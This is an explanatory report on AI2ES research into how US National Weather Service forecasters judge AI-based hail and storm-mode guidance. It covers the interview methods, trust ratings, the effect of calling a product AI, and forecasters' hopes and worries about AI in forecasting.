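# How weather forecasters judge AI guidance: the AI2ES studies of trust

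## Weather forecasters, AI guidance and the AI2ES research team

In the AI2ES studies of trust, social scientists interviewed and surveyed professional weather forecasters about how they judge new tools built with artificial intelligence (AI). AI2ES is a research institute that develops trustworthy AI for forecasting the weather, studying the climate and monitoring coastal waters. Its main grant came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research in the United States. Most of the forecasters in the studies work for the National Weather Service (NWS), the branch of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that issues official US forecasts and warnings.

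### What an NWS forecaster does

The NWS divides the country among local Weather Forecast Offices. Each office has general forecasters, lead forecasters and a Science and Operations Officer, whose job includes bringing new research and tools into daily use. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) point out in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* that forecasters have sole authority to issue watches and warnings. A watch means that a hazard is possible, and a warning means that it is happening or about to happen. Even with a very good model, a forecaster decides whether to warn, and the forecaster's office is responsible for the result.

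Before deciding, the forecaster consults guidance, which here means any model output or tool that helps make the forecast, whether based on physics, statistics or AI. Most guidance starts from numerical weather prediction (NWP). An NWP model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses physical equations to calculate how the wind, temperature and moisture in each box will change and affect the neighbouring boxes. It starts from the current state of the atmosphere and repeats the calculation in small time steps until it reaches the hour being forecast.

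On a spring morning with a chance of hail later in the day, no storms have formed yet, so the forecaster works mostly from models. Several of these will be convection-allowing models, NWP models with a grid fine enough to simulate individual thunderstorms, and they may disagree about when storms will form and what shape they will take. The shape, which forecasters call storm mode, affects which hazards are likely. A supercell, a long-lived storm with a rotating updraught, is the most likely to drop large hail, while a line of storms more often brings damaging wind. The forecaster compares the models with one another, with the latest observations, and with a conceptual model, which is the forecaster's own understanding of how the atmosphere behaves in a given situation.

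By late afternoon the first storms are on radar, and the forecaster has minutes to judge whether to warn for severe hail from each storm, meaning stones at least an inch (2.54 cm) across. Failing to warn can put people in danger. A hailstorm at the Red Rocks Amphitheatre in Colorado injured 80 to 90 people in June 2023, and *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate* (McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom, 2024) cites it in arguing for earlier warnings. But if forecasters warn for hail that never falls, people may pay less attention next time. NOAA's experimental warn-on-forecast system is an NWP model meant for this stage of the day, but it takes so much computing that its predictions trail the observations by 15 to 30 minutes.

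Forecasters also have far more guidance than they can read in the time available. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024), one forecaster said, "There's so much out there now that you gotta pick and choose." Another praised a web page from the Storm Prediction Center, the NWS's national severe-storm office, mainly because it puts many measurements in one place for quick scanning. To use a new AI tool, a forecaster has to take time from tools they already know.

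### Two kinds of AI guidance

Much of the AI guidance researchers had built by the time of the interviews was post-processing. An NWP model runs first, and an AI program then converts its output into a forecast of something the model handles badly. Hail is a good candidate because it forms and falls on scales too small for current operational models to predict very precisely. Developers train the program on past model output paired with what actually happened, and it can then estimate the chance of hail from today's output. Forecasting centres have done this for decades with simpler statistics, such as linear regression. The AI programs use newer statistical methods, two of which matter for the interviews.

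One is the random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees into a forecast. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the simulated updraught exceeds a certain speed. People once drew up these flowcharts by hand, but an algorithm now builds them from data. The algorithm builds each tree in the forest from a different random sample of the data.

The other is the convolutional neural network, or CNN, which suits data laid out as a map. It passes small grids of numbers, called filters, across the map, and each filter gives a high value wherever a certain pattern occurs. Later layers combine small patterns into larger ones. Training adjusts the filters to bring the network's output closer to the known answers.

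The severe-weather interviews used one tool of each type. A random forest gave the probability of severe hail, and a CNN gave the probabilities that a storm in the NWP output was a supercell, part of a line (a "quasi-linear convective system") or disorganised. Both tools forecast up to 36 hours ahead, so they would help mainly with the morning's work in the example above, before radar shows anything to warn about.

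Global AI models go further and replace the physical forecast itself. A neural network trained on past weather uses the current state of the whole atmosphere to predict its state some hours later. The network then takes that prediction as its next input, and repeating this step produces a forecast for days ahead. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a well-known example.

Such forecasts still rely on physical models. The starting state usually comes from data assimilation, which blends observations with a physical model's estimate, and McGovern and colleagues note that developers also need traditional NWP models to train the networks. McGovern therefore classes GraphCast and similar models as "partial AI" in her February 2026 slides, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Weather*. She reserves "full AI" for systems that go from raw observations to a forecast with no physical model in between.

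This difference matters when deciding which guidance to trust. A post-processing tool inherits the errors of the NWP model it draws on, and an experienced forecaster may know those errors well. A global AI model has no equations that force it to obey the laws of physics, so it can in principle predict physically impossible weather.

The interviews ended in July 2023, when global AI models were still mostly confined to research. By October 2026, hurricane forecasters were increasingly using AI to make predictions, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, an NPR report (Meszaros, 2026). Forecasters answering the same questions today would probably have much more experience with AI guidance.

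### AI2ES and why it hired social scientists

NSF chose AI2ES in 2020 as one of its first seven national AI research institutes, with roughly $20 million in funding over five years, according to FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*. The University of Oklahoma leads the institute, and seven universities took part. The director, Amy McGovern, is a professor of computer science and meteorology at Oklahoma.

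The institute's funding has since run out. In June 2025, NSF emailed McGovern to say that it would not renew the grant (Riddle, 2025, *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project*). The institute had hoped for another $20 million.

The official explanations for the decision are hard to reconcile. The White House budget office told Riddle that the programme had "wasted taxpayer funds to place climate change hysteria in AI models". An NSF spokesperson praised the first group of institutes to FedScoop and said further awards remained possible. A former NSF employee, who did not know the reason in this case, guessed that the agency was preparing for a smaller budget. NSF gave the institute one more year to spend the rest of the original grant. McGovern said the decision "destroys AI2ES", though her February 2026 slides still list her as its director.

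From the start, the institute put social scientists on the same team as its AI developers and atmospheric scientists. McGovern and colleagues say this is because AI adds its own uncertainty to that of the weather, and people who distrust an AI-based warning may ignore or misread it. They also say that trust depends on experience with the model over time, its record in extreme events and whether the developers worked with the people who would use it, as well as on being able to see how the model works.

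The AI2ES team's favourite example is a neural network, in use since the late 2000s, that predicts when Texas coastal waters will become cold enough to stun sea turtles. Barge operators voluntarily stop traffic based on its forecasts, and the institute saw a chance to study how they came to trust it.

The risk-communication team carried out this side of the work. In its own slides AI2ES describes the output of an AI model as a form of risk information for expert users, which puts a hail probability on a forecaster's screen in the same family as a flood map or a medical test result. Four members of the team matter most for the forecaster studies:

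- **Ann Bostrom** co-leads the team and is a professor of environmental policy at the University of Washington. She took her doctorate in policy analysis and studies mental models of hazards, that is, how people understand a dangerous process and make decisions about it, according to the Washington State Academy of Sciences' *Ann Bostrom* profile.
- **Julie Demuth** has two degrees in atmospheric science and a doctorate in communication. She is a senior scientist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, where she also leads the Convergence Science Program, NCAR's effort to join up work across disciplines.
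- **Christopher Wirz** trained in science communication and led or observed every one of the 29 interviews. He was at NCAR then and is now an assistant professor and extension specialist at the University of Illinois, according to Illinois Extension's *Christopher Wirz* page.
- **Mariana Cains** comes from environmental risk assessment and studies why expert decision-makers find some risk information useful and actually use it. She is a scientist at NCAR, as the announcement of her April 2026 lecture, NCAR's *Integrating expertise* (2026), confirms.

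In August 2026, an environmental group was suing to stop the Trump administration from closing NCAR, Kusnetz (2026) reported in *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*.

### Working definitions

Trust is the degree to which someone relies on a person or thing under uncertainty. Trustworthiness, in the team's usage, is someone's assessment of whether, why and how far a person or thing should be trusted. In everyday English, by contrast, trustworthiness is a quality that a thing has regardless of how anyone assesses it. McGovern (2025) summarizes the team's view on a conference slide: "Trust is relational and trustworthiness is perceptual." The two can differ, as when a forecaster judges a hail tool highly trustworthy but does not rely on it during a busy shift.

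Cains and colleagues also define two terms for how well a person can understand a model. Interpretability is how well a person can understand how the model works without extra techniques, while explainability is how well they can understand it using methods applied after it is built. A small decision tree is interpretable because anyone can follow the flowchart from top to bottom. A CNN is barely interpretable, if at all, but a developer can partly explain it, for example with a heat map of the areas that most affected its output.

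A system is transparent when its developers disclose the relevant details of its data, processing and algorithms, so that users can work out its strengths and weaknesses for their own purposes.

Verification means checking past forecasts against what happened, using measures such as the false alarm rate. For a tool that gives probabilities, one simple check is to take every time it gave a 30 per cent chance of severe hail and see whether severe hail followed in about 30 per cent of those cases.

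### The data collections

Much of the evidence on how forecasters judge AI guidance comes from three data collections from 2021 to 2023. Two are sets of interviews, one about severe storms and one about coastal fog. Both focused on early-stage AI products that the NWS was not using. In the severe-storm interviews, the interviewers asked forecasters to think aloud as they read about a product.

Wirz and colleagues later pooled the two sets to study attitudes to AI in general, so the same 16 severe-weather forecasters appear in two papers. The pooled group of 29 has 15 general forecasters, 7 lead forecasters and 7 Science and Operations Officers. Eleven of the 29 work in the NWS's Southern region and two in Alaska.

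The remaining data come from a survey at the Hazardous Weather Testbed, a NOAA programme in which forecasters and researchers try out experimental severe-weather tools together. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* reports the results. Machine learning is the part of AI in which programs derive their rules from data, and it includes random forests and CNNs. Unlike the interviews, the survey included researchers and academics as well as working forecasters.

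| Data collection | Date | Participants | Method | Product judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe-weather interviews | October 2021 to May 2022 | 16 NWS forecasters | Short survey, then a structured online interview with think-aloud | Random-forest hail probabilities (7 forecasters) or CNN storm-mode probabilities (9 forecasters) |
| Coastal-fog interviews | December 2022 to July 2023 | 13 NWS forecasters | Structured online interview of the same general design | An early-stage AI product for coastal fog |
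| Testbed survey | 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment | Operational forecasters, researchers and academics | Survey | Machine-learning products compared with traditional guidance |

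## How forecasters judged two prototype AI tools

In the severe-weather interviews, Cains and colleagues showed each of the 16 forecasters either the storm-mode tool or the hail tool, which they had not seen before, and asked how trustworthy it seemed. The team invited only one person from each forecast office. The offices were in the NWS's Eastern, Central and Southern regions, according to *Interviews with NWS Forecasters related to severe weather*, the public record of the study's materials. The forecasters had worked for the NWS for one to 29 years, with a median of 16.

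Two researchers attended each online interview, one to ask questions and the other to take notes. Interviews typically lasted an hour and a half. Developers of the tools co-wrote the paper but took no part in the interviews or the analysis.

### The survey and the first rating

Before the interview, each forecaster filled in a short survey with a recent severe-weather event in mind that had been hard to forecast. They rated each of 20 attributes of guidance as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. They did this once for learning a new tool and once for using it on shift.

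At least half the forecasters called seven attributes essential in both settings. Three concern performance: how well the guidance verifies, how that compares with other guidance, and how it tends to go wrong. The other four were being able to compare the guidance with observations, being able to interact with it, knowing its input variables, and seeing which inputs had produced a given output.

Other attributes mattered at only one stage. While learning a tool, forecasters wanted to know how it derives its output, what data the developers trained it on and why it works or fails, and they wanted to try it on past cases. On shift, they cared more about comparing it with similar guidance for the same hour and seeing how its forecast changed over time. In either setting, fewer than half thought it essential to know who had developed a tool, which AI technique it used or how heavily it weighted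 each input. The low score for input weights is a little surprising, since many methods for explaining AI models are designed to show them.

The researchers returned to the same difficult event and asked which tools the forecaster had used, why, and how much the forecaster needed to know about how a product worked before relying on it. They then showed a slide with a sample map and basic background on the new tool, and asked for a rating from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). In some interviews, they did not call the tool AI until the end, but the label made no meaningful difference to the results described here, so they pooled the results.

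First ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Only four of the seven hail forecasters gave one, because the other three had too little information. Forecasters who gave low ratings had a similar complaint. Forecaster 8, who gave a 2, wanted to look at "a whole slew of things" first, including a comparison with observations. Forecaster 10 gave the storm-mode tool "a solid 8" because it matched how they expected the storms to develop.

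### Six cards and a second rating

The forecaster then opened a virtual board with six cards, each linked to a slide about one attribute of the tool. They read each slide while thinking aloud and moved its card to a panel marked "Decrease", "No Impact" or "Increase". Four cards covered the same attributes for both tools, and the other two were specific to each tool.

| Card | Forecasters shown it | Raised trustworthiness | No change | Lowered it |
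| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Model technique | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 16 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive output (storm mode) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Use with a different NWP model (storm mode) | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Input variables (hail) | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with the Storm Prediction Center's forecast (hail) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

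These are the counts as printed, but the training counts add up to only 14. In total, forecasters marked a card as raising trustworthiness 71 times and as lowering it 3 times.

After the cards, the ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9 out of 10, and most were 7 or higher. There was no pattern by years of experience.

Verification had the broadest effect. Several forecasters singled out the false alarm rate, the probability of detection (the share of real events that the tool caught) and the reliability diagram, which plots forecast probabilities against how often the event followed. The two forecasters it didn't influence said they lacked the information to interpret the statistics. Forecaster 8 read the results correctly but was also unsure about them, because the hail tool seemed to do well on low-probability events, where guidance usually does badly.

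Forecasters' reactions to the technique and training cards depended partly on how the developers had made the training data. For the storm-mode tool, people had labelled images of simulated storms by hand. Forecaster 7 thought this was a good sign, "assuming the human knows what they're doing", but Forecaster 16 worried about "differences in opinion and some lack of consistency".

The way the storms were labelled supports Forecaster 16's point. *Diagnosing Storm Mode with Deep Learning in Convection-Allowing Models* (Sobash, Gagne and colleagues, 2023) describes how ten experts labelled 2,627 storms. Some storms received five labels each, and for 90 per cent of these at least three experts agreed on the main category. This is a fairly weak test of agreement, because five people choosing at random among the three categories would pass it about 63 per cent of the time. The final dataset used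 only the first label for each storm.

### Why the ratings rose

Forecasters first checked a tool against their conceptual model of the atmosphere. Forecaster 10 found nothing in the storm-mode map to "set off any alarm bells". Forecaster 5 noticed a supercell behind a line of storms, where they would not expect one, and wanted to check the inputs to find out why. The interactive display helped with these checks because forecasters could step through the forecast hour by hour with simulated radar underneath. All nine who tried the display said it made the tool more trustworthy.

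This check is quick and can catch nonsense, but it favours tools whose output matches the forecaster's expectations. A tool that always matches them adds little. Forecaster 10 remarked that a forecast that clashed with their expectations would not necessarily be wrong.

Some forecasters also liked the hail tool's familiar features. Forecaster 9 was happy to see variables that they already used. Four of the seven hail forecasters credited the tool for its comparison with the Storm Prediction Center's outlook, some of them because the two were in "good agreement". That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers had designed the tool to resemble the Center's product. *Calibration of machine learning–based probabilistic hail predictions for operational forecasting* (2020) reports that the adjusted probabilities closely match the Center's outlook for the day, and suggests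 that the gain in reliability may increase forecasters' trust.

Forecasters were more enthusiastic about the storm-mode tool than the hail tool, because they saw the hail tool as close to something they already had, while the storm-mode tool met a need that no existing product did. Forecaster 15 said that probabilities for the storm modes would help in working out which hazards to expect. But Forecaster 4 struggled to interpret the tool's "disorganized" category and doubted its usefulness.

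Forecasters disagreed most about the card on using the storm-mode tool with a different NWP model. The developers had trained it on forecasts from a research model at NCAR, a version of the Weather Research and Forecasting (WRF) model, and then applied it to the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a convection-allowing model that NOAA runs operationally. Four forecasters rated the tool higher, some because they knew the HRRR well and the predicted storms made sense to them. Two rated it lower because the developers hadn't trained it on HRRR data.

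Evidence supports both reactions. When Sobash and colleagues tried the classifiers at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in 2021 and 2022, participants still found the HRRR version valuable and rated it only slightly lower on average. However, the HRRR is based on WRF and represents physical processes in similar ways, and the developers warn that the tool may not transfer as easily to other models. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Probabilistic Convective Hazard Forecasts Using The HRRR* (2024) found that even within the HRRR, neural networks trained on version 3 lost skill on forecasts from version 4. Those networks predicted hazards instead of storm mode, but the two cautious forecasters were worried about the same kind of mismatch.

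### Understanding a model or seeing it perform

Forecasters were divided on whether they need to know how a model works or only that it works well. Forecaster 3 would "latch on" to a model after seeing it perform, and said, "I don't need to know what was in it". Forecaster 11 thought it essential to understand how a model is put together, because that explains its output. Forecaster 7 wanted to know a product's strengths and limitations, but not necessarily how it was derived.

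How much forecasters want to know about a model's workings depends partly on timing. Forecaster 2 wants to know at the start what goes into a model, but cares less after coming to trust it. Forecaster 1 would like to learn how the probabilities are derived during preseason training, and would not expect to look it up on the day of a severe event. Forecaster 9 believes in understanding as much as possible "as a scientist", but makes an exception for warnings. In the survey, forecasters also put more weight on a tool's derivation when learning it than when using it on shift.

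Timing settles only part of the dispute. One argument for judging a tool by its performance is that forecasters have no time to study how everything they use works, as Forecaster 12 said of high-impact events. Another is that a track record reflects the complete tool, including flaws its developers do not know about.

The case for understanding how a model works is strongest when forecasters have little record of its performance, for example with a rare type of storm or a newly upgraded NWP model. Forecaster 2 said it was worth knowing whether even a trusted model is sensitive to dewpoint, a measure of moisture. A forecaster who knows this can trust the output less when the dewpoints look wrong.

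Both sides want to know when a tool is likely to fail, and at least half the forecasters called failure modes essential in both settings. Despite their different views, Forecasters 3 and 9 both declined to give the hail tool a first rating, presumably because Forecaster 3 had not seen how it performed and Forecaster 9 had seen too little explanation. The interviews did not test which kind of knowledge leads to better forecasts.

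### Forecaster 2 and the three phases

Forecaster 2 began with a low opinion of the hail tool and later rated it highly, at 8. The paper's text gives the first rating as 2, but its appendix lists Forecaster 2's explanation of that rating under medium ratings (4 to 6), so the increase was between two and six points.

Even so, Forecaster 2 "wouldn't completely trust it". They had learned what was behind the tool and seen some of its verification, but they had looked at only about two cases and knew that machine learning can produce spurious results. They would need to use it themselves before trusting it more. Earlier in the interview, they had said that a white paper or video about any model that worked well elsewhere would not convince them until they had tried the model a couple of times. Forecaster 14 was stricter, and said that using new guidance once or twice would not make it any more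 trustworthy.

Cains and colleagues conclude that forecasters evaluate new guidance in at least three phases, which can overlap:

1. **Introduction.** The forecaster sees the tool for the first time, along with information that its developers have chosen, and checks whether the output makes sense.
2. **Familiarization.** The forecaster investigates the tool outside forecasting duties, looking into its verification, its failure modes and its output for past cases.
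3. **Operational experience.** The forecaster watches the tool during real weather, compares it with observations and other guidance, and may start to use it.

Forecaster 2's move to 8 happened entirely during the introduction, the first phase. In the second phase, they might run the hail tool on past storms they remember well, and in the third, they would follow it through a hail season in their own area.

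The team observed only the first phase and inferred the other two from the survey and from what forecasters said about tools they already used. The inference seems reasonable, because several forecasters described such habits without being prompted by a three-phase scheme. Forecaster 11 does small case studies of summer storms to validate guidance, and Forecaster 4 sometimes looks at a new tool after an event to see whether it would have helped. But nobody followed a forecaster from first seeing a tool to using it routinely, so the study doesn't show how long the phases last or how many tools forecasters abandon along the way.

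A more recent example of the third phase comes from AICON, the German weather service's global AI model. *AICON* (2026) reports that forecasters have been comparing its output with the service's global NWP model and other systems in daily practice since September 2025. The developers consider these comparisons, along with objective verification, essential before full operational use.

### Essential attributes and persuasive ones

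In the survey, forecasters called verification, interaction and input variables essential, and the cards on these attributes mostly made the tools more trustworthy. The survey and card results for the developers seem to conflict. Fewer than half the forecasters thought it essential to know who had made a tool, yet 11 of 16 said that the developers card made the tool more trustworthy. The results for the AI technique differ in the same way.

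The most likely explanation is that forecasters were answering different questions in the two exercises. A forecaster can be impressed by information they don't need. The information on the developers card was also favorable, since the team included people with operational expertise from well-regarded institutions. Forecaster 11 thought it "very important" that operational forecasters had been involved. Some of the five forecasters who were unmoved by the card took it for granted that developers are experts.

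A later survey supports the lower estimate of how much knowing a tool's developers matters to trust. *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* (McGovern, 2025) reports that in a 2024 testbed study of global AI models, both forecasters and researchers ranked knowing the developers as the least important factor in their trust. Developers' good credentials probably help a tool when it is introduced, and matter less to forecasters who can judge its output for themselves.

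### Limits of the design

It is hard to tell how much of the rise in ratings the cards caused, because every forecaster saw a full set of six and no comparison group rated a tool twice without them. Some forecasters may have come to like the tool more after spending more time with it, or may have rated it higher out of politeness to interviewers from the institute that built it.

The project also decided what the cards contained. Each tool had one verification card, and forecasters found its results impressive, or at least comparable with the Storm Prediction Center's. Poor results would presumably have lowered the ratings, but no forecaster saw any. The 14 who marked verification up were therefore responding to a favourable record as well as to the developers having provided one. Cains and colleagues warn against using the counts as a checklist, because forecasters often marked up the same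 card for different reasons.

Forecasters can also rate a tool highly after an hour with the slides even if it has serious weaknesses. When Sobash and colleagues tested the storm-mode network on storms held back from training, its top choice matched the experts' label for 51 per cent of supercells and only 31 per cent of lines. It classed most of the lines as disorganized. The network's probabilities were more informative than its top choices alone, but a forecaster on shift would need to know that it tends to mislabel lines in this way.

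The ratings record what forecasters said about a tool that nobody was using to forecast. Cains and colleagues suggest comparing such statements with what forecasters do in real training sessions and operations. They stopped after 16 interviews, when few new ideas were coming up. That is a sensible way to collect the range of reasons forecasters give, but it cannot show how common each reason is across the NWS. Outside researchers can inspect the survey data and interview materials, but not the confidential transcripts.

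### Advice to developers

The team advises developers to expect a long evaluation and to help forecasters carry it out. Developers can help by giving forecasters basic information about a tool's technique, inputs, training and verification, and by letting them explore how its predictions change over time and how sensitive it is to each input. Training data should cover a wide range of places and storm types, because forecasters asked whether the data represented their own region. Forecaster 13 suggested a short training module that staff could return to as a refresher. Forecaster 15 thought the interview slides were enough to start training an office.

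The other main recommendation is to involve forecasters from the start, as partners who help decide what a tool is for. The team proposes doing more social science research during development and having developers shadow forecasters at work. The evidence for this recommendation is less direct, because the study did not compare tools built with and without forecasters. It consists mainly of what forecasters asked for and their warm response to the storm-mode tool.

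Forecaster 5 simply wanted researchers to let forecasters look at new products. This forecaster complained that products are sometimes held back, but understood that researchers do this because a new product may not work very well and may mislead the forecasters who try it.

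## Forecasters' views of AI in general and the effect of the label

Wirz and colleagues studied what forecasters think of AI in general by combining the interviews with 16 forecasters about the hail and storm-mode tools and the 13 interviews about coastal fog, then analysing the answers to four general questions. They also built a small experiment into the interviews to test whether calling a product AI changes how forecasters judge it.

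### Two versions of the interview

The team randomly assigned each forecaster to one of two versions. In one, the interviewers and slides described the product as "AI/ML" (artificial intelligence and machine learning) throughout. Seventeen forecasters got this version, ten in the severe-weather interviews and seven in the fog interviews. The other 12, six from each set, heard it called only "new guidance" until the end. The rest of the description, including the name of the technique, was the same in both versions.

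All 29 answered questions about what the terms AI and ML bring to mind, whether one is more meaningful to their work, and how they feel about using AI/ML in forecasting. The interviewers then told the 12 that some developers and meteorologists consider the guidance they had just reviewed to be AI/ML, and asked whether this changed how they thought about it. Finally, they asked the 12 whether it would matter if guidance they regularly used turned out to be AI/ML too.

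The 17 forecasters gave their general opinions of AI before seeing the product. The 12 forecasters gave theirs after reviewing it, because the team did not want the questions to influence the review. The findings on openness to AI therefore combine answers from forecasters who had not yet seen a prototype and forecasters who had just spent a long time with one.

### "Machine learning" or "artificial intelligence"

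Only one of the 29 forecasters preferred the term "artificial intelligence". Some had no preference, and most chose "machine learning", though several weren't sure why.

Some forecasters knew "machine learning" as the term they met at work. Forecaster SF10 had heard it at meetings of the American Meteorological Society, but did not know whether it meant the same thing as "artificial intelligence". (SF stands for a severe-weather forecaster and CF for a coastal-fog forecaster.) Others thought "machine learning" better described how developers have always made guidance. It sounded to CF08 like "a more advanced technique of what we've been doing for a long time". That description fits post-processing tools better than global AI models. "Artificial intelligence" reminded some forecasters of films and news stories about robots taking over. SF14 said, "You never see in the movies AI going right."

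Forecasters and AI developers also mean different things by "trustworthy", "explainable" and "interpretable". *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary results from asking more than 25 forecasters what these terms mean for AI guidance. The forecasters talked about their own experience with a product, its interface, and whether they could use it when communicating with colleagues, emergency managers and broadcasters, whereas the AI literature concentrates on performance and technical understanding. For example, a developer might call a tool explainable because it comes with a heat map, while a forecaster wants to know how to explain the forecast to an emergency manager.

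### Learning that the product was AI

None of the 12 said that learning the product was AI made them think worse of it. Several did not care; as SF13 put it, "guidance is just that, guidance". They were more interested in how well the product verified and whether it helped with difficult forecasts.

Some forecasters said the label would make them more enthusiastic. SF16 said they would probably assume that a product using machine learning was better than one without it, but admitted that this "probably wouldn't be the right way to think about it". This assumption is also a problem because the label does not show how well a product performs.

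CF05 was neutral to slightly negative about machine learning but became more positive after seeing how much the fog product resembled familiar guidance. SF10 thought training could use such familiarity by first telling sceptical forecasters that a model they have used for years contains machine learning.

CF09, who had done machine-learning research for a master's degree, said it was "extra important" to know what data the developers had used to train the product, and where. Otherwise, the AI label made little difference to CF09 and, if anything, made the product more appealing. But CF09 was "really skeptical" about replacing physical models entirely with machine learning.

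### How much the experiment can show

In the severe-weather interviews, Cains and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between the two versions. Both results are weak evidence that the label has no effect.

One reason is the small number of people. If one forecaster in ten across the NWS would think less of a product on learning that it was AI, a random group of 12 would still have a 28 per cent chance of including none of them. The severe-weather comparison is between ten forecasters and six, who were also divided between two tools, so ordinary differences between people could easily hide an effect of about a point on the 0-to-10 scale.

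The 12 forecasters were also reporting on their own reactions, and people do not always know what influences them. Someone who has just called a tool trustworthy in a recorded interview may also be reluctant to take that back because of a label. Comparing ratings between the two randomly assigned groups avoids these problems because nobody has to say whether the label mattered, but it would need many more participants.

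Several of the 12 also worked out that the product was AI, mostly from the name and description of the technique. Nobody did so in the earliest interviews, but it became much more common later. The two versions were nearly the same for these forecasters, which would shrink any difference between the groups. The label was also always "AI/ML", so the experiment did not test whether "AI" alone would have done worse. Many forecasters disliked that term, which suggests it might have.

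The results count against widespread hostility to AI. If a third of forecasters objected to AI products, a random group of 12 would have less than a 1% chance of containing no objectors. This inference assumes that forecasters answered frankly and that objectors were as likely as anyone else to take part.

### Familiarity and openness

Wirz and colleagues sorted all 29 forecasters by how much they knew about AI and by how open they were to using it.

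| | Category | Description | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity | Do not know much | Little or no knowledge of AI | SF10 had not learned about it at school |
| | Some but fuzzy | Knows a few details but is unsure of them | SF14 knew it was "some statistical method" |
| | Experienced dabbler | Has used an AI product, read papers or heard talks | CF03 used Colorado State University's machine-learning forecasts in an NWS forecasting challenge |
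| | Formal training | Studied AI at graduate school | CF09 used machine learning in master's research |
| Openness | Open, but… | Open, with reservations | SF12 was excited but worried about job security |
| | Generally open | Open, without much further comment | CF05 thought it could be "really interesting" |
| | Highly supportive | Strongly in favour | SF15 "can't wait for more of it" |

None of the forecasters opposed using AI in forecasting. Most were in the two more cautious categories of openness, and a sizeable group had taken the initiative to learn about AI. The two with formal training in AI were among the younger forecasters, so familiarity may rise as more people join the NWS with this background. Good experiences also seemed to improve forecasters' views of AI. SF01 had a positive impression of machine-learning algorithms after trying them at the Hazardous Weather Testbed and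 seeing them improve on the version then in use.

Wirz sorted the forecasters' views into themes using video clips and field notes. Demuth, the forecasters and NWS managers from every region in the study then reviewed the themes, which is a reasonable check on whether they make sense to people who know the job. But the paper mostly describes the size of each group with words such as "some" and "most", so readers cannot tell whether the forecasters who knew more about AI were also more open to it.

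The authors give two reasons to be careful about the lack of opposition. Forecasters may have felt uncomfortable criticizing AI in front of researchers who work on it, and those who disliked new kinds of guidance may have declined to take part. The team chose offices and job roles at random, but drew a replacement whenever an office lacked the time or an interested forecaster.

Forecasters interviewed later had more to say about AI. They were more likely to mention particular systems, such as the global AI models GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Some had used AI products in operations, whereas earlier interviewees had encountered them only in experiments. Later interviewees also had more reservations, although the number of highly supportive forecasters stayed about the same.

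Rapid progress in AI may explain some of this apparent change over time, but so may differences between the two groups of forecasters. The severe-weather interviews had all ended by May 2022, and the fog interviews began that December, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. The later forecasters were also dealing with a different hazard and a different product. Six of the 13 came from Alaska and the Western region, which had no one in the earlier set, and only two were Science and Operations Officers, compared with five of the earlier 16.

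### What forecasters hoped for

Most forecasters hoped that AI would give them better guidance than they have now. Many thought it could find patterns in more data than a person can examine. CF10 said that forecasters try to recognize patterns too, but "we're not that as good as maybe we think we are".

Several forecasters wanted faster models. SF16 had heard that machine-learning models can run faster than the HRRR, and said that forecasters are always looking for the latest run. Others hoped for finer detail in space and time, or for AI that corrects known errors in existing models.

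Forecasters also wanted better guidance because it would leave them more time to explain the forecast. CF11 expected the job to be "completely different" within a decade or two. Forecasters would become something like translators of science, spending less time studying guidance and more time with partners such as the Coast Guard.

### What they feared

Several forecasters worried that AI would miss extreme or rare events because it has too few examples to learn from. Developers usually train a model to reduce its total error across the whole dataset, and a handful of extreme cases has little effect on that total. One forecaster, CF09, would trust a physics-based model over a machine-learning model trained on only one extreme event in the relevant county.

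CF09's "biggest fear" was that people would come to trust a tool and then use it outside the conditions represented in its training data. CF09 said a machine-learning tool "could totally fall apart" there, more so than a physical model, because it isn't constrained by the laws of physics. The fear is partly about forecasters, since a tool's good record in ordinary weather could encourage them to rely on it when it is least reliable.

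Some forecasters thought AI might be too much of a black box. CF10 valued verification but also wanted "a bit of a peek under the hood", to see the inputs and what the AI was picking up on. CF10 compared this with the National Blend of Models (NBM), an NWS product that combines forecasts from many models, and said forecasters trusted the NBM more once they could see more of its ingredients. Other worries were that AI guidance might jump around from one run to the next, and that forecasters could not really judge AI products before using them.

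Many forecasters also mentioned the fear that AI would replace them or remove them from the forecasting process. CF08 thought it would probably "take a lot of what my job is". SF10 had heard colleagues predict that everything would become automated, but was not "that doom and gloom". Unlike the technical worries, this fear grows as the models improve. A forecaster may trust an AI product completely and still dislike what it means for the profession.

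Even so, forecasters said that better forecasts mattered more. SF12, who found the threat to job security "kind of a scary thought", favoured any technology that would help the NWS save lives and give the public more confidence in its forecasts. Wirz and colleagues conclude that forecasters' commitment to the agency's mission outweighs their fear of being replaced. The forecasters may well have meant what they said, but public servants are also unlikely to say in a recorded interview that they would put their jobs ahead of public safety. Wirz and colleagues recommend that the NWS offer basic training in AI and tell forecasters clearly how it will or will not change their roles.

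### Two mistaken expectations

Several forecasters believed that an AI product keeps learning from its own successes and failures. CF01 described machine learning as "learning about what it's doing and how to fix itself". Some systems do work this way, but developers usually train a model on a fixed dataset and then leave it unchanged while it makes forecasts, though they may retrain it from time to time.

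A forecaster who expects a tool to correct itself may forgive an error that will recur in the next similar storm. The tool can even get worse without changing if the model that supplies its input changes, as with the HRRR's upgrade to version 4.

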